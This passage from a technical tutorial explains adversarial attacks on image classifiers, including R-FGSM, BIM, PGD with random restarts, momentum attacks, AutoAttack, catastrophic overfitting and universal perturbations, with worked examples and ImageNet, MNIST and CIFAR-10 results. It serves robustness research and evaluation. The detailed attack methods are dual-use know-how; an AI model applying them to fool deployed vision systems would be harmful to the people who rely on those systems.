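This smaller gain may also leave less margin if someone later compresses or blurs the image.

R-FGSM can therefore never beat FGSM on a linear classifier. In the four-pixel example, FGSM with a budget of 8 flips the label, but R-FGSM with α = 4 flips it for only 3 of the 16 possible combinations of random signs.

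R-FGSM does better than FGSM when the gradient at the original image is misleading. In the bent loss curve above, half the random steps move the pixel to +8. The slope there is positive, so the gradient-sign step continues to +16 and the loss reaches 2.82. The other random steps move the pixel to −8, and the gradient-sign step brings it back to 0, where the loss is 0.10. The average loss is 1.46, compared with 0.04 for FGSM. Two gradient-sign steps of 8 do worse than R-FGSM here, because the misleading gradient makes the first step move the pixel to −8 and the second returns it to 0.

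### Versions that share the name

Software libraries do not always implement this algorithm. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a widely available version of R+FGSM that can repeat the gradient-sign step, and its example code takes two steps with ε = 8 and α = 4. With these settings, a pixel whose gradient stays positive ends at +4 or +8, depending on its random start. The average is 6, so the first-order gain is 75% of FGSM's instead of the 50% from a single step, but this requires a second gradient computation. Setting the number of steps to one gives the original attack.

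The name can also refer to a method with a different random start. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) uses "RFGSM" for a 2020 method developed for training. *Torchattacks* lists that method separately as FFGSM.

### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr's group compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16. The table gives top-1 error rates. All three attacks in it aim at the least-likely class, so the single-step column shows a close variant of FGSM.

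| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error rate on every network. It made by far the biggest difference on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where it beat two gradient steps. Tramèr's group concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. Two gradient steps did better on the other four networks, including the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. So R-FGSM improves on a single step with little extra computation, but it can replace a second gradient step only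 when gradient masking is severe.

Tramèr's group proposed that R-FGSM does better than FGSM because the gradient is more useful a short distance from the image. This explains the improvement on ordinary networks better than R-FGSM's shorter perturbation does. A full step of 16 can overshoot, but Kurakin's results suggest that this explains little of the difference. On an ordinary Inception v3, reducing the single step from 16 to 8 raised the error rate only from 70.5% to 72.8%, and reducing it to 4 gave no further improvement. On Kurakin's adversarially trained network, no budget from 2 to 16 brought the error rate above 26.5%.

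The random step was less reliable on MNIST, where the group compared ordinary FGSM with R-FGSM. It raised the error rate of one adversarially trained network from 4.3% to 40.6%. But a network of the same design that randomly discarded some input pixels during training had an error rate of 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R-FGSM. Discarding pixels probably made the training perturbations more varied and so reduced masking.

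### Transfer

The random step makes perturbations transfer less well to other models. When perturbations computed on Inception v4 were tested on the standard Inception v3, the random step lowered the error rate from 43.8% to 42.6%. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, it lowered the error rate from 36.3% to 31.4%.

Tramèr's group describe R-FGSM's transfer rate as much lower than FGSM's, but between the three standard networks the error rate was only 1 to 4 percentage points lower. The drop was largest when perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 were applied to the standard Inception v3, where the error rate fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. That is not far above the 22.0% of images that the standard network mislabels with no attack. R-FGSM is therefore mainly useful to an attacker with access to the target's parameters, since FGSM is simpler and stronger for black-box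 attacks.

### From attack to training method

If the random step exposes masked gradients, training on R-FGSM examples might prevent masking. Tramèr's group tried this on MNIST. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images), the network correctly classified over 90% of R-FGSM examples but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD.

Ensemble Adversarial Training was more successful. It computes some of the training perturbations on other networks whose parameters stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss function. For Inception v3, the highest error rate over a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. Many-step white-box attacks still worked about as well as before.

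Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the random start with two changes. They drew each pixel's starting change uniformly from −ε to +ε, instead of choosing only between −α and +α. They also took a larger gradient-sign step, of 1.25ε in the recommended version, and clipped the result to the budget. Training with this attack takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. Their CIFAR-10 results, for a budget of 8, show how much the details matter:

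| Attack used in training | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Uniform random start, step of 8 | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Uniform random start, step of 10 | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Uniform random start, step of 16 | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong's group also compared their method with the original R-FGSM on MNIST, training ten networks with each method at a budget of about 77. The R-FGSM networks averaged 34.58% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so the result depended heavily on chance. Replacing only the random start with a uniform one raised the average to 72.92%. Adding the larger gradient step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

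Some of this robustness is real. Wong's group tested small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which can prove that no perturbation within the budget will succeed. At a budget of about 26, it certified 96.8% of images for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. But Schwinn and colleagues found that networks trained with the uniform start often masked their gradients. Those networks did well against gradient attacks but had no robustness to attacks that do not use gradients.

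### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table come from what Wong's group named catastrophic overfitting. A network becomes moderately robust during single-step training, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse at about epoch 23 of FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone testing only with FGSM would have thought the network had improved.

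Random starts delay the collapse but do not reliably prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the start Wong's group recommended raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6 to 9. At a budget of 10, accuracy under PGD was zero. As a partial remedy, Wong's group suggested testing the network with a few steps of PGD during training and stopping when accuracy drops.

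Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong's group thought it gave the network more varied examples, because FGSM and R-FGSM with α = ε/2 change each value only by −ε, 0 or +ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it helps by shortening the average perturbation, which makes the first-order approximation more accurate. They trained with plain FGSM at a reduced step of 7, stopping before any collapse, and reached 45.35% accuracy against PGD at a budget of 8. Training with the random start gave 45.60%, and FGSM with the full step of 8 gave 36.35%. They also moved every PGD training example to a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, which removed the variety that Wong's group considered important. This training gave 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

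These experiments show that randomness is unnecessary on CIFAR-10, but shorter perturbations cannot explain the MNIST results. By Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula, perturbations in the most successful MNIST version have an average ℓ2 norm about 82% of FGSM's. The original R-FGSM's are shorter, at 71%, yet it trained far less robust networks. The corner experiment also used PGD, so it shows only that a strong attack does not need variety, and a weak attack still might.

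*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start helps a network recover after it begins to overfit. In its experiment, training used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches (the small groups of images used in each training step) whenever the network began to overfit. The network overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust.

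### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026), a more recent study of single-step training, lists random starts and step sizes that adapt during training among the remedies. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training settings. It measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8. The random start of Wong's group averaged 43.09%, but with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs. PGD training scored 44.33%, or 50.49% when the network's parameters were averaged over the course of training. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during single-step training, reached 49.99% in 43 minutes, whereas PGD training took almost two hours. Good single-step methods can therefore nearly match PGD training, but the simple random start is no longer among the best.

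Two papers from 2026 investigate the cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen label. On this account, the network learns to respond to similar patterns in the perturbations and neglects the informative content of the images. This mechanism resembles label leaking and would explain why accuracy under FGSM jumps during the collapse.

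Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network at short intervals during FGSM training and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. Pan then moved the network's parameters gradually from a robust running average to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. This fits the 2017 argument by Tramèr's group that if robust and masked networks have almost the same training loss, training does little to favor the robust one.

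Pan's remedy resets the network's parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points. The underlying training method takes a random-sign step of half the budget, as R-FGSM does, then takes a full gradient-sign step and clips the result. It also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of four with it, and the runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the reset was triggered in only one of those runs, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also failed to prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually lost its robustness too.

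Pan's measurements also show that a few gradient steps may not reveal masking. During the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

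## The basic iterative method (BIM)

BIM replaces FGSM's single large step with many small steps and recomputes the input gradient before each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in their 2016 paper *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, in which they also photographed printed adversarial images. Many later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM.

### The algorithm

The attack starts from the original image x and repeats one update:

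x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y))}

The clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin's group set the step size α to 1, so each step changes a value by at most 1 and whole numbers stay whole. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8, 20 when it is 16 and 36 when it is 32. A value that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach the limit, and the rule adds a few more. The group chose the rule by judgement, to give the image enough steps to reach the limit while keeping the experiments from running too slowly.

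FGSM relies on the first-order approximation over the whole budget, while BIM relies on it only over a distance of 1 at each step. In the earlier example, where a step of size t raises the loss by 0.2t − 0.01t², FGSM with a budget of 16 overshoots the peak and gains only 0.64. BIM reaches the peak after ten steps and stays there because the slope is zero, so it gains 1.0.

### Why BIM's perturbations are finer than FGSM's

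With a budget of 4, BIM takes five steps. The table shows how two pixel values in a made-up image change over those steps. The gradient is positive at every step for the first pixel but changes sign for the second.

| Step | Gradient, first pixel | First pixel | Gradient, second pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 150 |
| 1 | + | 101 | + | 151 |
| 2 | + | 102 | + | 152 |
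| 3 | + | 103 | − | 151 |
| 4 | + | 104 | + | 152 |
| 5 | + | 104 (clipped from 105) | − | 151 |

The first pixel reaches the limit, and clipping cancels its last step. The second ends only 1 above its original value. Once it reaches 152, making it brighter no longer raises the loss, so BIM moves it back and forth. FGSM uses only the first gradient, which is positive for both pixels, so it would change them to 104 and 154. The combined change to the two pixels has an ℓ2 norm of 5.7 under FGSM and 4.1 under BIM.

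At a budget of 16, a value can reach the limit in 20 steps only if at most two of them move it away from that limit, so many values stop short. In images made with a budget of 32, Kurakin's group observed that the iterative perturbations looked finer than FGSM's and did not always reach the limit.

### Aiming at the least-likely class

The iterative least-likely-class method uses the same step size, number of steps and clipping, but lowers the loss for a target label:

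xₖ₊₁ = Clip{xₖ − α · sign(∇J(xₖ, t))}

The attacker chooses the target t, the least-likely class for the clean image, before the first step. Many small steps are more likely to reach t than one large step, because the attacker can correct the direction as the class probabilities change.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Kurakin's group compared FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about level until ε reached 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. By then people could not recognise the images either, so the late fall is weak evidence about the network. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below about 48 but stopped improving as the budget grew. The least-likely-class method made the network mislabel most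 images even at small budgets.

Their follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gives exact figures for ordinary Inception v3 networks. The FGSM column comes from a network with 76.8% accuracy on clean images, and the other two columns come from one with 78.3%.

| Budget | Top-1 accuracy under FGSM | Under BIM | Under the iterative least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
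| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

BIM looks unusually weak here. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten steps of BIM on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 and fooled the network on all 1,000 test images. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used Kurakin's step size and rule for the number of steps, with a budget of 15, and succeeded on 99.9% of images. The difference may come from the network or from the implementation of the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results.

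Kurakin and colleagues also tried BIM on the network they had trained on single-step examples. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%, which is another sign of gradient masking. They then trained on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suspected that they needed a much larger network. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded on smaller images. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against strong iterative attacks.

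### PGD and the random start

Mądry's group trained their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the random-start variant of BIM. Usage of the name varies, but *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) also uses it only for the random-start version. Projection moves a point back to the nearest allowed point, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the same as clipping. In the library that Papernot and colleagues describe, users can switch off the random start, which turns PGD back into BIM.

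The random start matters because BIM always begins at the original image, so it can end on a low peak of the loss and miss a higher one. This happens with the bent loss curve used earlier to explain gradient masking. The slope at the original pixel value is negative, so BIM lowers the pixel by 2, where the loss is 0.18. Moving in either direction from there would reduce the loss, so BIM stays near that point. The highest loss within the budget is 2.82, which occurs when the pixel is raised by 16.

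PGD with a uniform random start finds the higher peak whenever it begins above +2, which happens 44% of the time. Because a single run can fail, attackers usually run PGD from several random points and keep the best result. With five independent starts, the chance of finding the higher peak in this example rises to 94%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust, because restarts explore more of the space around the image.

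Mądry's group tested how much the starting point matters on real networks. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but of similar height and with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

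*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) later reported exceptions in four CIFAR-10 images. PGD failed on them even with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but an attack that targeted several wrong classes in turn succeeded. The loss surface around these images was fairly smooth, but across a large part of the allowed region its slope led PGD away from the successful perturbations, so more restarts help little when most of them begin there.

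BIM can also find a successful perturbation and then lose it, because it outputs the image from the last step. Cinà and colleagues point out that many attack programs have this flaw. Their benchmark instead records the best adversarial image found at any step.

### Transfer to other networks

BIM beats FGSM on the network used to compute the perturbation (the source network), but usually does worse on other networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin's group compared four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random parameters, a version of Inception v3 with different internal components, and Inception v4. They attacked 1,000 images on each network with a budget of 16. The transfer rate is the share of images that another network also mislabelled, out of those that the source network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.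 The table shows the range over all pairs of networks.

| Attack | Top-1 error rate on the source network | Transfer rate | Top-1 error rate on other networks, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The transfer rate overstates FGSM's lead for an attacker who perturbs every image. FGSM fools the source network on fewer images, and these are probably the easiest to fool on any network. When the group counted all images, FGSM still beat BIM for every pair, but only by 1 to 10 percentage points. Its lead was clearer in top-5 error, at 22–30% against 13–19% for BIM. The least-likely-class method barely raised the top-1 error on other networks above the roughly 22% that ordinary Inception v3 networks have on clean images.

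Kurakin's group suggested overfitting to the source network's parameters as "one possible explanation" but did not investigate it. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images. Similarly, a perturbation refined over many steps can depend on details of the loss surface that other networks do not share. FGSM uses only one gradient, so it has less opportunity to adapt to them.

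Two results from Dong's group support this explanation. When they increased the number of BIM steps from 1 to 10 on Inception v3, BIM's success rate on other networks gradually fell. They also attacked three networks at once by averaging their class scores, then tested the images on a fourth. An attack that has to work on three networks should overfit less to any one of them, and BIM transferred better than FGSM in every case. When Inception v3 was the fourth network, BIM fooled it on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. For ResNet-152, the rates were 43.5% and 35.9%.

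BIM can also transfer better than FGSM from a single network. In the same experiments, BIM perturbations computed on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 on 35.8% of images, compared with 32.7% for FGSM.

### Momentum and input variation

Dong's group changed BIM so that each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(xₖ, y)‖₁

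xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. The method worked best with μ at about 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Setting α to ε divided by the number of steps keeps the perturbation within the budget.

Suppose the second pixel's gradients in the two-pixel example kept their signs but were all the same size. Their running total would be 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. Because the total is always positive, momentum would raise the pixel at every step until it reached the limit, whereas BIM moved it back and forth.

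Xie et al. (2018) used a different remedy. Before computing the gradient at each step, they randomly resize the image and pad it with zeros, with a probability of one half. The perturbation then has to work at several sizes and positions, so it cannot depend too closely on how the source network responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. The table shows their results for perturbations computed on Inception v3 with a budget of 15. All the networks had classified the clean images correctly.

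| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| BIM with random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| BIM with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

An iterative attack can therefore be strong on its source network and still transfer well. This weakened the hope of Kurakin's group that poor transfer would protect networks from black-box attacks. Dong's group used BIM to attack six networks at once, and the resulting images fooled a seventh network, which had undergone ensemble adversarial training, 18.7% of the time. Adding momentum to BIM raised this rate to 40.3%.

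The reason momentum helps is less clear. Dong's group found that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than in BIM, and argued that this carries the image past peaks specific to one network. But they noted that steadier steps produce a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm, which may also help transfer. Momentum still did much better when they repeated the comparison with an ℓ2 limit. The larger norm could still explain some of the advantage, because BIM's steps can partly cancel as they change direction, leaving its perturbation well short of the limit.

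*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 competition in which Google Brain tested such attacks. Dong's group won both attack contests by combining momentum with several source networks. Xie's group later tested their own method on the competition's leading defences and official baselines. The method succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, 6.6 percentage points more than the winning attack.

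### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

BIM, PGD and their momentum versions search within a fixed budget for a perturbation that raises the loss. Other attacks, including the L-BFGS search of 2013 and the Carlini and Wagner attack, look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the Carlini and Wagner attack as optimising the perturbation under an ℓ2 norm.

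Researchers usually report the success rate for a fixed-budget attack, but the mean or median perturbation size for a smallest-change attack. Cinà and colleagues point out that these numbers are not directly comparable. Their benchmark measures how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. It also limits every attack to the same maximum number of forward and backward passes through the network, because one step can require many more passes in some attacks than in others.

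### Why BIM alone is a weak test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies several weaknesses of ordinary PGD that BIM shares. The step size is fixed, and results depend heavily on its value. The loss often stops rising after a few steps, and the attack does not adjust when this happens, so using many steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

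With the cross-entropy loss, PGD can also fail as FGSM did under defensive distillation, when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the network's class scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, was enough to make PGD far more effective.

They designed a replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

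DLR = −(z_true − z_wrong) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_true is the score of the true class before softmax, and z_wrong is the highest score of any other class. The scores z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third largest overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein also designed Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. They combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack:

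| Part of AutoAttack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps that raise the loss for the true class |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | Tries up to 5,000 random changes, without using gradients |

AutoAttack counts a network as fooled on an image if any of the four parts succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published defences. For 48 of them, they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the part most similar to BIM, but 0% under the targeted DLR version.

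Such large errors are less common on today's strongest networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading networks with 100 steps of PGD and the cross-entropy loss. Measured accuracy was 2 to 9 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network that scored 67.55% under PGD and 58.31% under AutoAttack. An error of 2 points may be acceptable for a quick check, but it can change the order of closely ranked defences, and a tester who runs only PGD cannot tell whether the error is 2 points or 9.

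### Standard tests in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Pan and Yao describe RobustBench as the most widely adopted benchmark of its kind. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that fixed-step PGD results are particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak or badly configured attacks can make networks look much more robust than they are.

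AutoAttack's main drawback is that it takes about 4,900 steps per image, so researchers sometimes shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version that omits the FAB attack, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. This version gave accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench ranking.

Other researchers have built faster or stronger replacements for AutoAttack. The 2024 paper by Xie, Zheng and colleagues introduces an attack that raises the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the true class. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks by at most 0.15 percentage points and took a quarter of the time. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) lists three other successors: LAFEAT, which also uses the network's intermediate layers; Adaptive Auto Attack, which chooses better starting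 directions; and Composite Adversarial Attacks, which automatically chooses which attacks to run and in what order.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a widely used checklist that also calls for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for the particular defence. DAWA, for example, targets defences that add dummy classes to the network.

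## How universal adversarial perturbations are computed

FGSM, R-FGSM and BIM compute a new perturbation for every image. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to any image that comes along. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the idea, define such a pattern by two conditions. Writing v for the perturbation and q for the fooling rate that the attacker wants:

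‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

P(label(x + v) ≠ label(x)) ≥ q

The first condition limits the size of the pattern, measured by the ℓ∞ norm (p = ∞) or the ℓ2 norm (p = 2). In the second, x is an image drawn at random from all the natural images that the classifier might be given. "Universal" therefore means most images rather than all, and the attacker sets the required fraction by choosing q. The attacker has only a sample of images, so a fair test of the second condition uses images that were not used to compute v.

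### Finding the smallest push with DeepFool

The original algorithm repeatedly finds the smallest change that moves an image into another class. For this step, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group used *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that three of them had published the year before.

For a linear classifier with two classes and a score s(x) = w · x + b, the boundary lies where the score is zero. The shortest way there is at right angles to the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples* gives the formula for the push d:

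d = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The four-pixel image of a 3 from the FGSM example had a score of 0.6 and weights of (0.02, −0.03, 0.01, −0.04). The squared weights add up to 0.003, so DeepFool's perturbation is −0.6/0.003 = −200 times the weights, or (−4, +6, −2, +8). It lowers the score by exactly 0.6. Its ℓ2 norm is 10.95, compared with 12 for the smallest FGSM perturbation that reaches the boundary, (−6, +6, −6, +6). DeepFool's norm is smaller because it changes pixels with large weights more than those with small weights, while FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

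A deep network has curved boundaries and many classes, so DeepFool works in steps. At the current point it replaces each class score z with its linear approximation. It then computes the distance to the approximate boundary between the original label c and every other class k:

distance to class k = |z_k − z_c| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖₂

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries, computes new approximations there and repeats until the label changes. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a final step that enlarges the perturbation slightly, for example by a factor of 1.02, so that the image lands beyond the boundary. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), DeepFool was meant to be about as efficient as FGSM while measuring more accurately how close an image is to being misclassified.

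### Building one pattern from many pushes

The universal algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise DeepFool finds the smallest extra push d that would change the label of x + v, and the algorithm updates the pattern:

v ← Project(v + d)

Projection clips each value to the budget under an ℓ∞ limit, as in PGD, and scales the whole pattern down under an ℓ2 limit. The algorithm makes several passes through the images and stops when the fooling rate on them reaches the attacker's target.

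Three made-up images with two pixels each show how the pushes combine. In this example, the pattern v = (v₁, v₂) is a point in the plane, the ℓ∞ limit is 10, and the boundary near each image is a straight line. Image A's label changes once v₁ + 3v₂ reaches 35, image B's once v₁ reaches 6, and image C's once v₁ + v₂ reaches 12.

| Image | v before | Smallest extra push | v after adding the push | v after projection |
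|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3.5, 10.5) | (3.5, 10.5) | (3.5, 10) |
| B | (3.5, 10) | (2.5, 0) | (6, 10) | (6, 10) |
| C | (6, 10) | none needed | | (6, 10) |

Projection undoes the attack on A by lowering v₁ + 3v₂ from 35 to 33.5. The push for B raises the sum to 36, which happens to restore the attack on A. C is already past its boundary when the algorithm reaches it. The final pattern changes all three labels.

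On real images, a push can undo an earlier one, so the algorithm needs several passes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the target rate. It also looks for any universal pattern within the limit rather than the smallest one.

### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group computed patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested the patterns on the 50,000 validation images. The table gives fooling rates at ε = 10. The last two columns show how each pattern affected the other five networks.

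| Network used to compute the pattern | Images used to compute it | Validation images | Other five networks, range | Other five networks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% | 47.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% | 62.4% |
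| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% | 61.3% |

The patterns worked almost as well on new images as on the images used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, so the attack doesn't need examples of every class.

Perturbations transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. But a high fooling rate on the source network did not predict good transfer. The pattern computed on VGG-19 had the lowest fooling rate on its own network, yet it fooled every other network on more than 53% of images. The pattern computed on ResNet-152 fooled no other network on more than 50.5%.

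The rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 also reflect the algorithm more than the networks. With an ℓ2 limit of 2,000, the same algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of images, compared with 78.3% under the ℓ∞ limit. Later methods fool VGG-16 on more than 98% of images at ε = 10.

Shuffling the images produced different patterns for the same network. Five GoogLeNet patterns looked alike, but the normalised inner product between any two was at most 0.1, meaning they were nearly at right angles. Blocking one pattern therefore does not block the rest. The patterns all tended to push images towards a few "dominant labels" that nobody had chosen in advance.

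The group tested a simple defence on VGG-F. They computed ten universal patterns and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with a probability of one half. A new pattern computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

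### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi's group replaced the DeepFool search with a direct optimisation. For N training images, the attacker looks for the pattern that gives the highest average loss:

maximise (1/N) · Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) over all v with ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one image can dominate this average. For example, one pattern might raise the loss on one of five images to 40 and leave the other four at 0.1, for an average of 8.08. Another might raise all five losses to 7, for an average of 7. Maximising the average would select the first pattern, even though it fools the network on only one image and the second fools it on all five.

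The remedy is to cap each image's loss at a constant β:

Ĵ(x + v, y) = min{J(x + v, y), β}

With β = 9, the averages become 1.88 and 7, so the second pattern scores higher. On ImageNet, a loss above 6.91 guarantees a wrong label, so a cap of 9 removes only the reward for further raising the loss on images the network already mislabels. In tests on Inception v3, the attack was more successful with this cap than without one.

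The attack processes the training images in random batches. For each batch B it makes one update, then projects v back to the limit:

v ← Project(v + α · sign(average over B of ∇Ĵ(xᵢ + v, yᵢ)))

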